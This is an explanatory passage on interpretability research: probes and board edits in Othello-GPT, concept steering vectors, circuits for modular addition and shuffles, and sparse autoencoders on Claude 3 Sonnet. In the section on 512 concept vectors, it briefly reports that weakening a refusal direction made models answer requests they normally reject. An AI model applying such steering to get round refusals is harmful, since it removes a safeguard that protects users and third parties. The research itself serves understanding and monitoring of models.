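Training Othello-GPT barely improved the linear probe's accuracy but made the nonlinear probe almost perfect. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

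### Editing the internal board

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a different board from them. They used gradients to do this, much as feature visualisation does to change a picture. Each edit changed one square, for example from white to black, and they repeated it in each layer from the fourth onwards. Then they checked whether the network predicted the moves legal on the new board.

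If the new board has eight legal moves, they take the network's top eight predictions and count the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. Each illegal prediction counts as two errors because it displaces a legal move, so an average of 0.12 means about one illegal prediction for every 17 boards.

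They also edited 1,000 boards into positions that can never arise in a legal game. On these, the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. It can't have learned the right answers from similar positions in its training games, so this is especially good evidence that it works out legal moves from its internal board.

The edits can also produce a heat map of the board. For each square, the researchers changed the network's internal representation of that square's state and scored the square by how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the high-scoring squares were almost always those that made the move legal. A heat map of the input could only have scored earlier moves, which are much harder to relate to the rules.

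### "Mine or yours" instead of "black or white"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and changed the question. They trained a linear probe to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the best accuracies they report for any layer:

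| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear, black or white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black or white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours or empty | 99.6% |

The two sets of names carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. To see why they make such a difference to a linear probe, suppose that one direction in a layer is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is:

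| Disc | Player to move | Ownership | Turn | Ownership × turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them. If we plot the four cases, the black discs are at two opposite corners of a square and the white discs are at the other two, so no straight line can separate them. A nonlinear probe can combine the two numbers in its hidden layer, which explains why the first nonlinear probes worked.

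The linear probe for black and white was right 75% of the time. Identifying every empty square and guessing the colour of the others at random would give about 76% accuracy, so the probe probably recovered little more than which squares were empty.

"Mine or yours" also suits the network's task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. With fixed colours, the network would need one rule for Black and another for White. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network alternates between the two sides as it predicts each move, whereas most people picture an Othello board in black and white.

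Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". Someone who had tried only a linear probe for black and white could have wrongly concluded that the network had no internal board, so a poor probe score is weak evidence that information is missing. They also give the example of a network that calculates gravity and stores the square of a distance. One researcher might call this a nonlinear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of distance squared, the quantity in Newton's law.

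The new directions made the edits simpler too. Instead of using gradients, Nanda and colleagues added a direction to the activations in every layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here d is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about as good as the gradient method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

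### How the network computes the board

A linear readout also helps trace where the information comes from. In a transformer, a layer's activation vector is the sum of the outputs of all the earlier components, so we can calculate how much each component contributes along a given direction.

Empty squares are the easiest case, because a square stays occupied once somebody has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer, the parts of the transformer that copy information between positions in the sequence, pass on which moves have already occurred. The vector these heads write for a played square points almost opposite to the "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite. The probe tells empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before these heads act and 98.9% afterwards.

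Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head switches between black's and white's moves every turn. This supports the "mine or yours" interpretation without depending on the probe. The researchers also found directions for which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting such a direction cut the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network seems to use this information. The edit worked less well than changing the disc's owner directly.

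Othello-GPT has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves. It can't update the board after each move, as a person might, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. The "mine or yours" probe is already 90.9% accurate at the first layer measured, and its accuracy rises gradually through the network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that a linear probe works even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

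But the internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appeared. This happened more often towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. They suspect that the network also has a simpler method for late positions. Edits to the internal board after move 30 still reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network continues to use the board late in the game.

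Other language models trained on Othello have given similar results. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of model on the game, including versions of GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven reached up to 99% accuracy at matching moves to positions on a board, without training examples that linked the two. The result holds across these designs, though all of the networks learned the same small game.

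### Did the probe do the work?

A high probe score can mislead in two ways. The network may contain the information without using it, as the toy network did with age. Or the probe may have learned the task by itself from other information in the activations.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses the second problem by giving the same type of probe another task that only the probe could have learned. The paper notes that earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, and suggests comparing them to craftspeople instead, because the result depends on their skill as well as their materials.

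Suppose the real task is to predict whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies the method to tagging of this kind, describes two steps for building the control task:

1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Walk" might become an adverb.
2. Replace every tag in the training and test texts with the random tag for that word, so that "walk" is an adverb wherever it occurs.

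The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, but a probe can still score well by memorising a tag for each word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe gets 97% of the real tags right and 71% of the random ones, its selectivity is 26 percentage points. A probe that got 97% on both would have a selectivity of zero, and its high score would be weak evidence that the network represents grammar. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones and about as accurate. Nonlinear probes were more accurate on the harder task of predicting which words depend on each other grammatically, and changes to their design could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy.

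Low selectivity on the control task is a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. If the probe had learned the random tags by itself, it should have been able to learn them from any activations. A likely alternative is that the activations identify each word, which makes even random tags easier to learn.

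Researchers now adapt the controls to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the correct labels among states at the same position, leaving only the effect of position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

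The objection that the probe, rather than the network, computes the board was partly right about the first nonlinear probes, which had to convert "mine or yours" into black or white. But those probes could not have computed the whole board, because otherwise they should have done much better on the untrained network, whose activations also contain some information about the moves. The linear probes have no hidden layer that could do this conversion.

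The edits answer the objection that the network might not use the information the probe finds. If the probe's directions had no role in the network, adding them should not have changed its predictions into the legal moves for the new board. The edits do need to cover several layers. When Li and colleagues edited a disc in one layer, the next layer sometimes changed it back, presumably because it still had access to the original moves. That makes the edits less precise, but it doesn't give another explanation for why the new predictions were right. The edits can't show that the network uses only the board, and the late-game results suggest that it uses other information too.

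### Vectors for 512 concepts

Othello is unusually easy to study because the rules determine the correct board after every move. Concepts like fear or boastfulness in language models have no comparable set of correct answers, but *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, applies the same strategy to them. *Science* published the paper in February 2026.

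The researchers looked for 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples of each: fears (of marriage or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), places a person might love (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace). Finding a vector takes three steps:

1. The researchers ask the model for its thoughts on general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness." In half of the prompts, they first tell it to personify someone with the concept, for example a fear of marriage.
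2. They record the activations in each layer at one token near the end of the prompt.
3. They train a classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart, and extract a direction from it.

Their classifier, a recursive feature machine, is nonlinear. To get a direction from it, they compute its gradient gᵢ at each of the n activation vectors and average the products:

M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the classifier's output is most sensitive on average. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its concept vector is the direction of its weights. The researchers steer the model with this vector in nearly every layer. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding a vector and steering with it took under a minute on one graphics processor and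 used fewer than 500 examples.

When asked about a famous photograph of the Earth, a model with the "conspiracy theorist" vector answered in the style of a conspiracy theorist. Weakening the vector for refusal made models answer requests they would normally reject, so the method can also help attackers. UC San Diego reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer, but the team could not test closed models such as Claude.

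MIT News describes the team as having steered more than 500 concepts, which makes the method seem more reliable than it was on smaller models. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested the 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B. With the original choice of token in step 2, steering succeeded for only 49.3% of them. They then tried another token, also a formatting marker between the prompt and the reply:

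| Class | Original token | Another token |
|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% |
| Places | 20.0% | 76.7% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% |

If the researchers had tried only the first token, most fears would have seemed to be missing from the model. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore choose the token separately for each layer, according to how strongly it attends to the added instruction. They also use that attention as the label instead of a yes or no, since an instruction about snakes affects a question about fear more than a question about the colour of the sky. These changes and a better choice of layers raised the success rate to about 95%. A failure to steer, like the failure to find black and white discs, may come from the method rather than the model.

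A success also proves less than it does in Othello, where the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal when a disc changes colour. There is no exact answer to how a person who fears marriage would discuss money. The added instruction also asks for a role, a fear and a particular subject all at once, so the resulting vector might represent anxious role-play in general. One could test this by comparing prompts about other fears, and by checking that the marriage vector does not make the model express a fear of spiders. Even if the vector passed, the model might not rely on it when processing ordinary text about marriage.

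As in the toy network, a direction that steers well may be a poor readout. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared steering and detection on 11 tasks. Directions from recursive feature machines worked for both, but directions from ReFT, a method for fine-tuning models, were unreliable for detection. Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that the same direction so often works for both. For example, telling English from Chinese is trivial, and there is no obvious reason the direction that separates them should also make a model translate.

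An early version of their paper tested detection on three collections of harmful, toxic or untruthful text. The scores below are for classifiers that take the activations of Llama 3.3 70B as input. They are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Content | Best classifier on activations | Linear regression on activations | GPT-4o reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
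| Harmful | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.127 |
| Toxic | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.544 |
| Untruthful | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.899 |

The classifiers beat GPT-4o, although they had the advantage of training on labelled examples, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A small model built to detect toxic messages did slightly better than any of them, scoring 0.772. Linear regression, which here combined information from all the layers, was nearly as good as the best method in every row. Simple probes like this take little compute to train, and they later became a baseline for judging sparse autoencoders.

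## A small network for clock arithmetic, worked out by hand

The Othello experiments found a representation of the board inside the network, but they did not explain every step from the list of moves to the prediction. Researchers have come closer to a complete account of a network with a much simpler task, adding two numbers modulo 113. Clock arithmetic is modular addition. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because the numbers start again after 12. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 = 7.

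In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task. It receives the two numbers as separate symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network looks up an embedding, a learned vector of 128 values, for each number. Four attention heads combine the embeddings, a layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result, and the output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

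The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

### The algorithm on a five-hour clock

Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns numbers into angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The algorithm has three steps:

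1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

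A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

Take a modulus of 5 and w = 2π/5, which is 72°, and add 3 and 4. The number 3 is at 216°, with a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59. The number 4 is at 288°, with a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of −0.95. Step 2 gives

cosine of the sum = (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81
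sine of the sum = (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59

This is the point at 144°, which is also where the number 2 is. Step 3 gives these scores:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

One frequency is enough for a modulus of 5, but with 113 candidates, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

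The network's features therefore have exact names, such as "the cosine of a's angle at frequency 14". Someone listing concepts to probe for would probably have tried "even" or "greater than 50" first.

### Evidence from the finished network

The first clue came from a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The attention and the neurons' activations also rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed.

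Nanda and colleagues then compared each step with the weights. If step 3 is right, the weights from the neurons to the answers should need only ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. A version built from only these ten differed from the real weights by less than 0.55% of their overall size. The cosines and sines of w(a + b) explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along these directions. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the output scores.

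The waves could still have been a by-product, so the researchers changed the network and measured its loss, the error that training minimises. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
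| Keep only the ten directions when reading the neurons | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

This is much stronger causal evidence than most neuron labels have, because the network still worked after the researchers replaced or removed nearly everything outside the explanation. Keeping only the key frequencies even improved its performance, so the formula describes a slightly better network than the real one, whose scores contain some variation that the formula leaves out.

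Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also worked by adding angles, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies, so a feature such as "frequency 14" in one network need not appear in another. The same algorithm appeared in two-layer networks and with moduli of 53 and 109. The cosines fit the scores less well in some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In three of these, they explained only 71 to 74% of the variance.

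### Watching the algorithm form

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for it in copies of the network saved during training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the output, so this loss falls as the algorithm improves. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs, so this loss rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm instead of memorised answers.

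During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between then and about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The algorithm was forming, but the memorised answers still interfered with it. Accuracy jumped only in the last phase, which ended at about pass 14,000, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers. The jump did not happen without weight decay or a similar constraint.

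*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. It also reports that a later account of grokking, as a competition between memorising and generalising, correctly predicted new effects. For example, in "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on less data. However, researchers could not have used the original measures to predict the jump, because they needed the finished network to find out which frequencies to measure. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

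### Clocks and pizzas

A network can put its numbers on a circle without using the algorithm above. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. They called the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the "clock" and found another, which they called the "pizza".

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying values from one embedding by values from the other. Attention can do that, but Zhong and colleagues also trained a network whose attention was fixed, so that it could only add the embeddings. This network uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the midpoint is 252°. Doubling that angle gives 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, so the answer is again 2.

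The disadvantage is that the midpoint can be close to the centre of the circle, where its direction is hard to read. The score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.81 for 3 + 4 but 0.31 for 1 + 3, so the correct answer to 1 + 3 wins by a smaller margin. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both midpoints are at the centre even though 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers.

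When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. In networks they trained with settings in between, stronger attention favoured the clock and weaker attention the pizza, with a fairly sharp transition. But only 34% of their one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones met their strict criterion for circular embeddings. The others also added correctly, using embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

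Neither paper had explained how the ReLU neurons do their part. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied this in pizza networks. To double an angle, the neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full turn. Each neuron has its own value of φ, which sets the position of its rectangle, and its activation helps set the rectangle's height. In the trained network, the angle in a neuron's output weights was almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights, as the formula requires. For the network's four frequencies, the sum over the neurons differed from the true integral by only 3 to 5%. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different starting weights, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, as the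 account requires.

Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula explains 98% of the variance in their pizza network's complete output, while the pizza formula explains 86%. Anyone classifying the network by that output would therefore have called it a clock. The neurons respond weakly to a second wave at twice their main frequency, which raises the correct answer's score when the midpoint is near the centre. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles at these doubled frequencies but thought they hardly mattered, since their network was 99.7% accurate without them.

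Later work disputes how much the clock and the pizza differ. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) summarises the original distinction as adding angles versus adding vectors. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders together identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In a pizza network with modulus 59, a neuron of frequency 15 that is strongly active for some number is also strongly active for numbers 4 higher or lower, since 59/15 is about 4. Its activity therefore narrows down the answer much as a remainder would, and neurons of other frequencies narrow it down further. The clock and the pizza could still be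 different calculations, because this account describes what they share at a more abstract level.

### Two explanations of the same shuffles

Modular addition is one example of a group operation. Another is combining shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and one shuffle followed by another has the same effect as a single shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that small networks solve such tasks by representing each element of the group as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplying the matrices. This would generalise the clock algorithm, since a rotation can also be written as a matrix.

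Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, which tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. In their account, neurons test whether the combined shuffle belongs to a particular coset, a set of shuffles such as all those that move card 1 to position 5. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and position, are enough to identify any shuffle.

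The evidence for this account looked strong. Removing the neurons that did not fit it left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. A ReLU discards half of the information about family membership, so replacing it with an absolute value should help. That change cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had missed part of the structure. The matrices move a small set of learned vectors onto one another, much as turning a cube moves its corners onto other corners. This accounts for both teams' observations and explains why networks learn one kind of 4 × 4 matrix more often than another. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first kind and at least 100 for the second.

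Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got qualitatively similar results. Interventions like these can refute an explanation, but results that fit an explanation support it less than they seem to, because they may also fit a different one.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter test is to use the explanation to prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced this approach with small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Running a network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of it. A good explanation should let a program prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that the method can test an explanation no matter how researchers found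 it, and that it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

For the shuffling networks, Wu and colleagues' program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the correct answer's lead in the idealised network and the most by which the real network's lead could differ. If the idealised lead is 2 points and the difference can't exceed 1.5, the real network must be right. The program counts the inputs for which the idealised lead is larger than the greatest possible difference.

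Wu and colleagues tried it on 100 networks. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For roughly half of the networks, they could guarantee nothing. They found that many of these networks did not match the explanation, for example because some of the necessary neurons were missing. With the coset explanation, they could guarantee nothing for any network. They do not take this as strong evidence against it, since a cleverer proof might have done better.

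A proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Small, patternless deviations in the weights would mostly cancel out in practice, but the proof must allow for all of them pushing toward the wrong answer. *Compact Proofs* identifies the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle. The same problem affects the pizza networks. The neurons' approximation was off by 3 to 5%, but without running every input, Yip and colleagues could only guarantee upper bounds on the error of 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency.

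### Which conditions made this possible

The researchers knew the correct answer for every input and could run the network on all of them. They also already knew the mathematics that suited the task. If nobody had thought to use a Fourier transform, the embeddings would have looked like arbitrary lists of numbers. The network was also tiny, with one layer, and was trained on a single task. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand it, and they note that larger models use many more circuits to solve much harder tasks.

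The Othello network meets some of these conditions because the game has exact rules, but the network is bigger and nobody could run it on every possible game. A language model meets almost none of them. No formula specifies the right continuation of a sentence, and no known transform separates the model's features the way waves separate the parts of modular addition. Researchers can still find small tasks with exact answers inside a language model, but selecting only those would be the streetlight interpretability that Sharkey and colleagues criticise.

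Even these conditions did not prevent mistakes. Stander and colleagues had the complete data, a small network and well-developed mathematics, and they still warn that it is hard to be confident in an explanation. Later researchers could check the disputed explanations by testing each one on every input, whether 12,769 sums or 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, so any check of its explanations has to rely on a sample or on a proof that nobody yet knows how to write.

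## A dictionary of features for Claude 3 Sonnet

Nanda and colleagues could analyze their modular-addition network because mathematicians had long known how to rewrite a list of numbers as waves. Nobody has a ready-made list of the features in a language model, so researchers train sparse autoencoders to learn one from the model's activations. In 2024 Anthropic trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in public use.

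### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so a full list of features needs more directions than there are neurons. Working out how strongly each feature is present then means solving for more unknowns than there are equations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Monosemanticity* that this can be done when only a few features are present at a time.

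The autoencoder is a network with two layers. Its first layer, the encoder, computes an activation for each entry i in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the language model's activation vector, eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. Because of the ReLU, most entries can be inactive for any one input. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from the active entries:

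x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one entry, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which discourages using many entries, and λ sets its strength. The penalty adds up the entries' activations instead of counting the active ones, because a count doesn't change when an activation changes slightly and so provides no useful gradient for training. Each activation is multiplied by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the entry's direction. Without this factor, training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

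For example, the two-neuron layer that stores "cat", "car" and "boat" uses the directions (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). Suppose the decoder has learned these directions, the encoder uses the same ones with a constant of −0.2, c is zero and λ is 0.4. A picture with a strong "cat" feature, of size 2, produces the activation vector (1.74, 1).

1. The encoder multiplies this vector by each entry's weights, which gives 2, −1 and −1. Adding the constant gives 1.8, −1.2 and −1.2.
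2. The ReLU leaves 1.8 for "cat" and 0 for the other two.
3. The decoder computes 1.8 × (0.87, 0.5), which is about (1.57, 0.9).

The result is close to the original vector but slightly too short. Two other decompositions would have matched it exactly:

| Cat | Car | Boat | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

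The first row works because the three directions add up to zero, so adding 1 to every entry doesn't change the reconstruction. We therefore can't use reconstruction error alone to distinguish a picture of a cat from a picture of a cat, a car and a boat. The penalty rules out the first row, but it also gives the last row a lower total loss than the correct answer. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage.

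### A trial on one layer

Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent superposition rather than undo it. They trained language models in which very few neurons could be active at once, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things, because the training loss can favour this. Suppose four equally common features each call for a different next word, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Training minimises the average of −ln(probability given to the correct word). If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three words, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability between two words, for an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even without superposition.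 An autoencoder's squared error doesn't create this incentive, which is one reason to train an autoencoder on a finished model instead.

The test model had one layer with 512 neurons, and the main dictionary had 4,096 entries. One of the researchers rated entries and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation instead of just the top. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it represented. The median dictionary entry scored 12, and anything above 8 was fairly easy to interpret. He rated only 162 entries and neurons in all, but the gap is large.

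One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active. Among tokens that activated it strongly, the share was 98%. A dictionary for a second network, trained from different random weights, contained a closely matching entry. To measure coverage, the researchers ran the model on the reconstructed activations. The reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and a dictionary of 131,072 entries preserved 94.5%.

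### Thirty-four million entries

The method could still have failed on a large model, and training a dictionary for one is expensive. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. They used the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. The dictionary's training data contained no images and no conversations in chatbot format.

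| Dictionary | Entries | Dead entries | Entries still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,048,576 | About 2% | About 1.0 million |
| Medium | 4,194,304 | About 35% | About 2.7 million |
| Large | 33,554,432 | About 65% | About 12 million |

A dead entry is one that was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The large dictionary has eight times as many entries as the medium one but only about four times as many live ones. In every dictionary, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

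The dictionary has millions of entries, so finding a particular one is hard. The researchers usually gave the model a short prompt about a concept and looked at which entries were most active, with the help of labels that Claude had written. Often the most active entries only reflected punctuation or grammar. In those cases, the researchers used several prompts that shared the concept and discarded entries that were also active on prompts without it.

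They also checked that typical entries were interpretable. They compared 100 random entries with 100 random neurons, using OpenAI's method of scoring labels but with Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, in place of GPT-4. The entries scored significantly better. For 82% of the entries tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry, so the dictionary had not simply rediscovered neurons.

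### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Feature number 31,164,353 is the most active feature in the large dictionary on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next four most active features respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

Templeton and colleagues wanted to know whether text that activates the first entry is really about the Golden Gate Bridge. They collected about 1,000 of its activations and asked Claude 3 Opus to score each one:

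- 0 if the label was irrelevant to the text
- 1 if it was only vaguely related, or related to a distant part of the text
- 2 if it was loosely related to the words that activated the entry
- 3 if it cleanly identified them

The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge and scored well. Some weaker ones were on other bridges, monuments and sights in San Francisco. This might mean that the model uses low activations for related ideas, that the dictionary has not separated the features cleanly, or that the label is slightly wrong. The researchers worry less about the weak activations because they affect the model's output less.

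These scores measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the entry is active. They don't measure the opposite error, where the concept is present but the entry is inactive, as when the "days of the week" neuron did not respond to Thursday. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, partly because it is hard to collect text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they took the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every language, the bridge entry had the highest average activation in the dictionary.

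The entry for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to images. It was the most active entry on a picture of the bridge, after excluding entries that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Because the dictionary was trained only on text, this is strong evidence that the entry represents the bridge rather than a string of letters, which its top text passages alone could not have shown.

To test the entry's effect, they fixed its activation at a chosen value a for every token and left the unexplained part of the activation vector alone. With each direction scaled to length 1, this amounts to

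x′ = x + (a − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

which is steering along dᵢ, much as Nanda and colleagues did with the discs in Othello-GPT. When a was ten times the largest activation in the training text, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

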